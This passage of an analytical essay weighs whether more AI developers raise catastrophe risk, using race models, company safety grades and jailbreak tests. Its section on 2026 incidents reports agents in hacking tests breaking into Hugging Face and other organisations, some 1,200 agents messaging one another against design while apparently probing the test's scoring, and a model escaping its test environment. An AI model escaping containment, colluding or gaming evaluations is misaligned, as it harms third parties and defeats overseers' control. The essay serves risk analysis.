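If only the first developer's failure matters, adding a developer can lower the risk. When the same three developers, with risks of 2, 2 and 20 per cent, each have an equal chance of being first, the overall risk is the average, 8 per cent. Removing a careful developer raises it to 11 per cent, because the careless one is now more likely to be first. Adding another careful developer instead lowers it to 6.5 per cent. If any developer's failure were enough, the same addition would have raised the risk.

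Assuming that every developer is equally likely to arrive first is optimistic, since skipping safety tests saves time. If the careless developer has a 60 per cent chance of arriving first, the risk is 12.8 per cent. Alexander describes this situation as a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. It shows why people who expect a sudden jump in capability care so much about who leads.

The number of developers can also affect whether anyone reaches the decisive level. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of getting there, and a winner has a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe. The risk is 2.5 per cent with one developer, 4.4 per cent with three and 4.9 per cent with six. Each additional developer adds less risk, because someone else is increasingly likely to succeed anyway. If the technology is coming regardless, the character of the first six developers matters more than whether there is a seventh.

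Policy partly determines whether the first system decides the outcome for everyone. Forethought's researchers were very concerned about a decisive advantage but thought that good countermeasures could make it very unlikely. A government could put outside overseers into the leading project, or require it to offer rivals cheap access to models close to its best. It could also make the leader sell the trained weights of any older model that used a tenth as much effective computing as its best. Such measures would keep rivals close enough to affect the outcome. They would also move the world out of the third structure and make the dispute about containment relevant again, so they are clearly an improvement only if containment works reasonably well.

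### The urn and the apple

Readers of Forethought's article argued over this choice of structure in the comments on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. A critic compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are aligned AIs, which share their developers' intended aims, and some are misaligned. More projects mean more draws, so somebody is more likely to draw a misaligned one. The critic stressed that this is true even if nobody is racing, and that racing makes things worse by adding misaligned balls to the urn and encouraging people to draw faster.

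The argument holds only if a bad draw does more harm than a good draw can undo. The critic claimed that it does, because an attacker trying to cause human extinction or loss of control would beat a defender with similar resources. The critic's reasons were that humans die easily and would give in to threats against their families, and that terrorists often succeed. Engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons also seem to favour attack. On this view, an aligned AI that arrives three months before a misaligned one would be of little help.

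These examples are suggestive, but some are stronger than others. Successful terrorist attacks show that determined people can kill some of their targets, but not that they could kill or subdue everyone. The critic conceded that killing all of humanity with current technology would be hard, and instead pointed to extortion as a route to power. The pandemic example is stronger because a pathogen spreads by itself after release.

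The critic wanted a tightly controlled process instead of many separate draws. Developers would inspect each ball carefully, use any aligned AI to improve alignment research, and draw again only when confident of the result. The critic thought regulation strict enough to achieve this would amount to centralisation anyway.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the article, disagreed with the urn argument. Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that it was not obvious that going from one project to two or three was bad overall. She worried more about a misaligned AI with no equals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. Davidson summed up the argument as "one bad apple spoils the bunch" and proposed the opposite possibility, that "one good apple saves the bunch".

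Davidson listed three things that a single responsible developer could do for everyone. It could find and share an alignment method that works for very capable systems. It could show experimentally that ordinary training produces power-seeking AI, which would push other companies and regulators to act. Or it could develop commercially viable safety practices, so that rivals could no longer claim that safety was impractical. He thought that closing four of the five leading companies at random would make such evidence meaningfully less likely.

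The critic granted that an alignment method, if someone found and shared it, would have a 75 per cent chance of changing the overall risk, compared with 30 per cent for experimental evidence and 20 per cent for better practices. But a company would have to give valuable secrets to its competitors, and the critic had seen little sharing of safety research that was useful in products. In Hirshleifer's terms, Davidson was describing a best-shot good, and the critic doubted that the best shot would reach everyone else.

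Davidson also pointed out that a developer could use aligned AI without sharing the method, for example to test whether rivals' systems were safe. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The single project has a 60 per cent chance of failing. With five projects, three unsafe systems are certain to exist. Catastrophe is then certain if one failure is enough to cause it, but the world is safe if the two aligned systems can contain the other three. His preference is sound if they have at least a 40 per cent chance of containing them.

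Neither side thought that one structure would hold forever. Davidson expected the good apple to win "by a large margin" at the capability levels of the time and for the next few years, but allowed that this could easily reverse once AI became superhuman and could design world-ending weapons. In a later exchange, he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six. The same pattern appears above when containment can cope with one failure but not several, although Davidson did not derive his view from such a model.

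### Theft from one project or three

A careful developer can still cause a catastrophe if somebody steals its model. The critic applied the same reasoning to theft, using openly invented figures. Suppose a hacker has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model from a single central project. With three projects, the hacker must divide the effort and each project may be a less attractive target, so the chance falls to 33 per cent for each. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent.

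In this example, three projects would be as secure as one if the chance of theft from each fell to about 21 per cent. If splitting the hacker's effort three ways cut each chance to a third of the original, the overall chance of theft would be 42 per cent, and three projects would be more secure than one. The result therefore depends heavily on how fast the chance falls as effort is divided, and the critic's drop from 50 to 33 per cent is a guess about that.

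Other readers of the article disagreed about how the number of projects actually affects security. One argued that the security of several projects "ends up being that of the weakest link", and that more projects mean more people who could leak or spy. Hadshar answered that three companies with 100 employees each could become one government-backed project with 1,000, which would give spies more people to approach. She added that such a project would signal to China that the technology was worth stealing. She accepted that one project would probably be more secure than several, but thought it mattered more whether each was secure enough. She expected that the US government could protect two to five projects very well.

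### Repeated draws and the unilateralist's curse

People often confuse the urn argument with the unilateralist's curse. The curse arises when several well-meaning actors can each take the same risky step and each judges its value separately. If one of them overestimates the benefit, it goes ahead even if all the others correctly hold back. The most optimistic actor therefore decides for everyone, and a larger group is likely to have a more optimistic member.

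Suppose that releasing a certain kind of system would be a mistake, and that each developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. With three developers judging independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 27 per cent, and with six it is 47 per cent. The risk rises with the number of developers even if none of them is reckless or selfish.

The curse has the same formula as repeated draws but a different cause. In the curse, the actors disagree about a question that has one right answer, whereas in repeated draws they could all correctly agree that each new system has a 5 per cent chance of being misaligned. The critic on LessWrong made this distinction and described the urn problem as a reason to take such a risk as few times as possible.

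Developers can reduce the unilateralist's curse by sharing evidence and agreeing not to proceed while most of them think a step is too dangerous. But if everyone's estimate of the danger is already correct, sharing opinions won't reduce the risk from repeated draws. Only safer systems, better containment or fewer draws will.

### Counting chances as well as developers

If each new system has an independent 5 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure among three systems is 14.3 per cent, whether one developer trains all three or three developers train one each. If the risk per system stays the same, centralisation lowers the total risk only when the remaining project trains fewer systems than the separate companies would have trained together.

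AI Safety Fundamentals describes a dangerous period that begins when somebody knows how to build a powerful AI and ends when somebody knows how to do so safely. The faster capabilities spread, the more actors can make a catastrophic mistake during that period. About a year after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3, researchers at Huawei released one of similar size, and roughly six developers had done so within another half year.

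If p is the risk per developer per year, three developers for one year carry the same risk as one developer for three years. Extra developers could therefore offset the danger they add, but only if their research shortened the period in proportion to the number of developers. That condition is demanding, and even harder to meet if those who join late are less careful than those already there.

A catastrophe can also require more than one failure but fewer than all of them. AI Safety Fundamentals gives two examples of how a minority could be enough. A single organisation might deploy a highly capable misaligned system, or a small share of the world's businesses might deploy many weaker systems that are dangerous together. In the second case, the number of businesses deploying the systems matters as well as the number of developers near the frontier, because thousands of companies could be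 running one developer's flawed model at once.

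## How much does care differ between developers, and where have failures occurred?

In the last section's example, the careless developer was ten times as likely to fail as either of its rivals. Nobody has measured that ratio for real companies. Researchers have graded what companies publish about their safety work and tested how easily people can get the companies' models to help with a crime. Since July 2026, there have also been a few recorded cases of AI agents breaking into real organisations. The developers of those agents are mostly not the ones with the worst grades.

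### Grades for nine companies

The widest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers, and sent it to seven outside experts. Each expert graded companies in the areas they knew best, using fixed standards instead of ranking the companies against one another. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

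| Developer | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | F | D+ |
| Zhipu AI (graded as Z.ai) | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | F | D |
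| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's, but nobody knows how to convert these grades into chances of catastrophe. The range is also narrower among companies near the frontier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three developers indisputably near it, scored between 2.01 and 2.66. Including Meta and Alibaba, which qualify by some measures, extends the range down to 0.87. Moonshot, whose Kimi models lead the Chinese field on the Intelligence Index, has no grade, though its grade would matter more than Mistral's to anyone worried about the least careful developer near the frontier. The institute chose its nine companies in April, partly from the Arena rankings, and did not include Moonshot.

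The existential safety column grades how well each company is preparing for systems that match or exceed human abilities. The best grade is a D+, and six of the nine companies failed. Judging by these grades, the experts thought none of the companies was careful enough, whereas the weakest-link argument tends to assume that all but one or two developers are careful.

A safety framework is a company's written policy for recognising when a model has become too dangerous and deciding what to do about it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve of these policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18.

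A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Combining the best governance practices would have scored 75 per cent, while the median company scored 20. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. None of these practices requires a scientific breakthrough. In Hirshleifer's terms, some company has already made the best shot, but most of the others haven't adopted it.

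The sample of twelve also makes developers as a whole look more careful than they are, because it includes only companies that have published a framework. The Future of Life Institute found no framework at Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

### Care or disclosure?

Both sets of scores rely mainly on what companies publish, so they don't separate how careful a company is from how open it is. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places in its index, and the four that did not took the bottom four. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but not answering also lowers a company's score directly, because answering is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorses a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could decline to endorse that call without making its models any more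 dangerous.

The Chinese results fit this worry. Zhipu and Alibaba failed on risk assessment, which the experts had to judge from the testing that companies disclose. Both got a C- on current harms, which draws heavily on outside tests of the models. That was better than Meta and just behind OpenAI and Google. This suggests part of the gap between the American leaders and their Chinese competitors is a difference in what they disclose, though the grade for current harms also reflects military work and publicised incidents.

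A count of safety results from Chinese companies points the same way. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published results for 31 of the 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and September 2026, or 3.6 per cent, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Only nine of the 31 had results available by launch day. SemiAnalysis counted only specific findings about a specific model and did not let a flagship's result cover its smaller versions, which lowers the percentage for any company that releases one model in many sizes. The firm warned that a missing result does not prove a missing test, and DeepSeek says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models. But a regulator trying to identify the least careful developer cannot use tests that no outsider can see.

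The two ratings also overlap. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own experts did the grading. SaferAI measured companies against a risk-management scheme that some of its staff had proposed earlier. Their agreement in putting Anthropic first therefore counts for less than two independent opinions would. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) likewise cautions that the index does not certify how safely a model behaves in use.

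### Tests of the models themselves

Trying to defeat a model's safeguards tests them without relying on what its developer publishes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, but those on Google's and xAI's did not. xAI's failure is consistent with its F in the index. Google's is more surprising, because it has the third-best grade and the same mark for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI.

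The US government has tested Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 per cent. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from their task.

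These are the largest measured differences between developers, but they come from an interested party. In the announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" and praised American dominance. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and a gap of 94 to 8 would remain wide even with sizable errors. The bigger problem is that the figures are old, and CAISI's later evaluations of individual Chinese models mostly don't update them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers capability, censorship and adoption, and its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers capability and cost.

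In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on hacking tasks and published the results as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with every kind of attack the institutes tried and that its safeguards blocked nothing. The institutes had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure those models' full ability, so the results don't show how much better those safeguards would have done.

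Nearly all developers share some failings. The American company Scale AI worked with CAISI to test about 30 frontier models on 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. Raising the worst developer to the level of the others would do little to fix this weakness.

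### When anyone can download the model

A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for suspicious use, block accounts and add new filters. It gives up these controls when it publishes the model's weights. People who download an open-weight model can also retrain it to remove its refusals. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* says such models "can be stripped of any guardrails".

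Once a model's weights are released, the risk of misuse depends on the least scrupulous person who has a copy, however conscientious the developer was, and the developer can't correct a mistake later. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. The committee wants to promote American alternatives, but its basic point, that nobody can recall a file from everyone who has saved it, is hard to dispute.

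The number of developers publishing weights may matter little. Someone planning an attack will pick the most capable open-weight model, so a second model of the same strength adds hardly any danger. Shutting down nine of ten open-weight developers would achieve almost nothing if the tenth had the best model. How far the strongest open model trails the closed ones is a more useful measure.

Estimates of that lag range from about four to nine months. The UK institute had earlier put it at four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. In NIST's spring 2026 evaluation, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, and noted that DeepSeek's own choice of tests had made the lag look like only two. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, expected that Chinese models might fall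 up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers).

This limits how long other developers' caution can be effective. If an open model matches the restricted Mythos 5.2 in four to nine months, Anthropic's restriction will have delayed wide access to those capabilities by only that long. The delay may still be well worth having if defenders use it to repair the flaws such a model can find.

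For now, the open models probably wouldn't cause a catastrophe in the wrong hands. Semafor's columnist thought the Chinese ones couldn't yet do much damage. The two government institutes were a little more worried, judging that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access and told it to attack. That could lead to many crimes without any single one being a disaster.

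### The intrusions of 2026

The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, before any of the following cases became public, so its grades can serve as a rough prediction of which developers would have accidents.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability and should never have reached a real target. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not establish that its own agents had probably been responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, and then moved to contain them.

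METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated afterwards. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), it reported that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Hugging Face's own response limited the harm. The Decoder reports that the company needed real effort and the help of open-weight models to fend off the attack, which is a point in favour of publishing such models. METR says the agents broke in, so the defence apparently only stopped them from going further. Luck also played a part, because METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, and seven hundred agents with a more destructive aim would have been harder to stop.

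OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). In this case, OpenAI itself disclosed the probing in late September, hours before it paused training of its newest models.

Anthropic's cases took longer to come out. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Harmful software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the public may have waited three months or more to hear of the earliest. Anthropic was slow either to notice the breaches or to disclose them, and neither is reassuring in the company with the best safety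 grade. It did report the breaches itself, though, and Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that it disclosed a fourth incident in September.

In August an American security firm, Frontier Security, reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a British government environment for testing hacking skills. The model did not break into another organisation. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the American companies with similar breaches. An outsider could find the Kimi escape because anyone can download the model and test it. Open weights make it harder for a developer to hide a flaw, but they also make it impossible to withdraw the model.

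The Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's breaches and the Kimi escape all began in tests of hacking ability. Such tests reward a model for breaking into computer systems, and their safety depends on a barrier between the test and the internet. If several developers rely on the same barrier and it has a flaw, all their models can get through it, however much the companies differ in other ways.

### Did the failures come from the least careful?

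The index's ranking would have been almost backwards as a forecast of which companies would have accidents. Anthropic and OpenAI, which ranked first and second of nine, account for every confirmed break-in described here. Meta ranked fourth, and none of the incidents involve the three companies that received an F.

Careless companies are not necessarily safer. The highest-graded developers also have the strongest models, and a stronger model can do more damage after the same lapse. In the institutes' July assessment, the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent. They took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. On a simulated company network, the strongest closed model completed the whole attack in six or seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 in one. Ten attempts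 are too few for a precise estimate. Still, if agents from Moonshot and OpenAI escaped equally often, we should expect far fewer successful intrusions from Moonshot's.

Developers also differ in how hard they look for safety problems and how much they disclose. Suppose a careful company has two incidents in a year and reports both, while a careless one has ten and reports one. Anyone counting public reports would think the careful company was twice as bad. A company that publishes safety results for few of its models may also disclose few of its accidents.

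This explanation fits Anthropic's cases better than the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's breaches became public because Anthropic announced them, whereas Hugging Face noticed the attack without OpenAI's help and would presumably have noticed agents from DeepSeek or xAI too. But tracing an attack is harder than noticing it. OpenAI identified the agents as its own, and a more secretive developer might have kept quiet and left the source unknown. AI agents could be behind some of 2026's unexplained intrusions, and there is no good way to know how many.

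Incident counts are also hard to compare because careful developers run more tests for dangerous abilities, and the accidents happened during those tests. A company that never tests whether its model can hack will have no accidents in hacking tests, but it also won't know whether the model it releases can hack. A fair comparison would require the number of incidents per test, or per thousand hours of agent work, and no developer publishes that.

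There have been too few incidents, with too many possible explanations, to tell which company is the most dangerous for its level of ability. But the incidents do count against the simplest version of the weakest-link argument, in which risk depends only on carelessness. Raising every developer to Anthropic's standard in June would not have prevented Anthropic's own breaches. A developer's chance of causing serious harm also depends on how capable its models are and how much it uses them, and in 2026 those two factors seem to have mattered more than differences in care.

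The weakest-link argument could look much stronger in 2027. If the lag is four to nine months, then between November 2026 and April 2027 models from developers with a D- or no grade should reach the hacking ability that the leading American models had in July 2026. Differences in capability will then explain less of the difference in how much trouble developers' agents cause. If Moonshot's or Alibaba's agents still cause no more trouble than OpenAI's did, and outsiders can detect such trouble, then care matters less than the argument implies.

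### Are reckless developers too incompetent to matter?

One reply to the weakest-link argument is that a company careless enough to cause a catastrophe will be too careless to build anything capable of causing one. On this view, securing a model takes the same discipline as keeping a training run from failing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, reject the idea that the most reckless companies will naturally be the most incompetent. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's management knew about and played down a flaw in the 737 MAX's flight control system, and two crashes killed 346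 people. Both firms were giants in competitive industries and still are. The page's AI example is xAI, which won a contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025 while a version of its chatbot was identifying itself as Adolf Hitler.

These examples show that a reckless company can be competent. They are weaker evidence about what usually happens, because companies that cut corners and went bankrupt don't become famous examples. Boeing and Volkswagen also had decades of good engineering before their scandals, which a new AI company may lack.

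The grades partly support the claim. The three developers that score highest on the safety index also lead in capability, and the companies graded F trail them. But money could also explain this pattern, since a rich company can afford both a large safety team and a lot of computing power. In China, the export controls that Ahmed describes hold back careful and careless developers alike. FAR.AI's results also count against the claim, because Google's safeguards failed even though Google is competent at building AI.

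A careless developer may not need to be very skilled, because it can copy other developers' models. House Homeland Security Committee investigators concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. This is disputed in at least one prominent case. Semafor notes that some experts doubted the White House's claim that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. But if the committee is even half right, a company can acquire much of a careful developer's ability without adopting its precautions.

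The claim is reassuring only if reckless developers stay too far behind to do serious harm. A lag of less than a year is much too short for that, particularly for misuse. The claim also assumes that competent developers are safe. OpenAI was competent enough to build agents that could break into Hugging Face, but it took nine days to find out that they had done so.

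## Does competition among many developers make each less careful?

The calculations so far mostly gave each developer a fixed chance of failure. If competition pushes developers to skip precautions, a new developer adds its own risk and also raises everyone else's, which would make the weakest-link argument much stronger.

The heads of two leading AI developers have more or less said that competition makes them less careful. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this to mean that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. However, it was easy for Hassabis and Amodei to endorse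 such a pause, since nobody expects one.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The result affects everyone, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

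The maximum µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If µ is 6, it helps a sixth as much.

Teams also care who wins. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

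Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. The team also loses ε/n, because its carelessness causes a disaster only if it wins. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses total safety.

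In this version, adding teams raises the danger because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the advantage it gets from cutting corners stays the same.

When teams know their own capability, strong teams can take precautions and still win, while weak ones skimp on precautions for a chance of winning. If everybody's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes no precautions if it has no lead.

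With enmity at 0.5, these formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| What each team knows | µ | Two teams | Three teams | Six teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 63% | 76% |
| Everybody's | 1 | 42% | 53% | 72% |
| Nobody's capability | 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 6 | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Everybody's | 6 | 8.1% | 11.8% | 21.8% |

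Extra teams usually raise the risk of catastrophe, with two exceptions. They do no harm where every team already chooses total safety. They lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because a larger field is more likely to have a strong winner and only weak teams take risks with safety.

Information also adds danger, and the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on µ and on enmity. With µ at 1, publishing every team's capability makes the race a little safer than if each team knows only its own, but with µ at 6 it makes the race far more dangerous, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks.

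The public case is the closest to the AI frontier in 2026, where anyone can look up roughly how the leading companies compare. In this case, adding teams always increases the danger because the winner's lead is likely to be smaller. But each team in the model chooses its safety level once and can't react to what the others do, which is a serious limitation because real companies watch one another every week.

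Lower enmity reduces the risk whenever the risk is above zero. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The winner keeps less, so losing matters less. If developers pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as their own success, effective enmity halves. With three teams, public capabilities and µ at 6, the risk then falls from 11.8 to 6.1 per cent. However, the winner might be powerful enough to break the promise.

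### Are two rivals worse than six?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, by the economist Mattias Polborn (2025), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. In its model, every developer ends up with a product, and the least restrained product determines the risk of a catastrophe that would strike all of them. Any developer stricter than the least careful one lowers its chance of winning without making the world safer. All of them therefore relax to the same level, which depends on the preferences of the most reckless developer.

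Adding players makes everyone more careful in Polborn's model, even though the model resembles the weakest-link argument. In his numerical example, winning is worth a tenth as much to the players as avoiding the catastrophe. His formula gives a risk of 6.7 per cent with two players, 6.1 per cent with three and 3.9 per cent with six. If small advantages are much more decisive, the figures are 42, 39 and 29 per cent. A sole developer would have no reason to take the risk because it would have nobody to beat.

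Polborn argues that having more competitors makes each one more careful, because a slight advantage is less likely to win a crowded contest, while the catastrophe is just as bad for whoever causes it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, adding teams doesn't change the advantage of cutting corners, but it makes a team less likely to suffer the consequences.

Polborn's result holds only if no player values winning more than it fears the catastrophe, newcomers are no more reckless than the existing players, and the players settle on the best available equilibrium. Total recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium as well. In the milder version of his example, adding a fourth player like the other three lowers the risk from 6.1 to 5.2 per cent, but adding one who values winning three times as much raises it to 13.6 per cent, because the others relax their own standards to keep up.

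Polborn has since co-written a model in which more firms do mean more danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that an industry has a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, they put more of it into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a firm suffers in a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

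Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the effect of racing. In his scenario, three companies race through the last stage before superhuman AI in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace that was best for all three together, the same stage would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent as inputs from a published scenario, so the comparison illustrates rather than measures how much racing could raise the risk.

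Gan finds that adding companies makes each one race harder if a fixed total danger is divided among them, because each then takes into account a smaller share of the harm its speed causes. If each company instead adds its own danger, each may slow down as the field grows. Total risk still rose in the cases he calculated, because more companies could fail.

So rivalry is harmful in all the models, but each additional rival makes it worse in only some of them. In *Racing to Ruin*, even a monopolist keeps going until extra profit no longer justifies the extra risk, and competing firms never stop earlier than a monopolist would. Most of the harm could come from adding a second developer. If so, cutting the number of developers from six to two might leave much of the competitive pressure in place. In Polborn's model, that cut would increase the pressure.

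### When will a leader pause?

A company can slow down, watch what its rivals do and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment. A safety threshold, representing progress in making AI safe, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm's system improves at full speed. While the more capable of the two systems is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm earns more as its own system improves and less as its rival's does.

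Either both firms race forever, or they follow a pattern Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. In pacing, the firm behind runs at full speed to catch up. The leader races to a chosen distance (possibly zero) above the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, both advance at the speed of safety progress.

Whether pacing can last depends on the size of the hazard from racing. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is so profitable that no agreement to pace will hold. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, but permanent racing by both firms cannot, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival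 never did. Between these two thresholds, either pacing or permanent racing can last. For example, if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

In this middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9 and a leader that starts slightly ahead, exactly on the safety threshold. If the follower will pace after catching up, the leader slows down and both stay safe. If the follower will race regardless, the leader races too, because racing at once is worth 0.3448 to it, 1.5 per cent more than the 0.3396 from slowing down until the follower catches up.

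Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain. A low hazard makes it harder, even though two firms that race forever in this model eventually meet disaster when the risk in any one year is small. If safety is already far enough behind, waiting for it to catch up means giving up more than the firms will accept, so they keep racing.

A firm that keeps its new systems hidden before release can also build a lead before its rival notices and responds. In part of the range where pacing is possible, it lasts only if this delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals raises the danger, but the teams in their model can't respond to what they learn. Openness about internal systems becomes useful once firms can answer a rival's pause with one of their own.

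### What changes with more than two firms?

Models in this field usually have two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also uses a two-player model, but acknowledges that the real race may include many private companies and smaller states.

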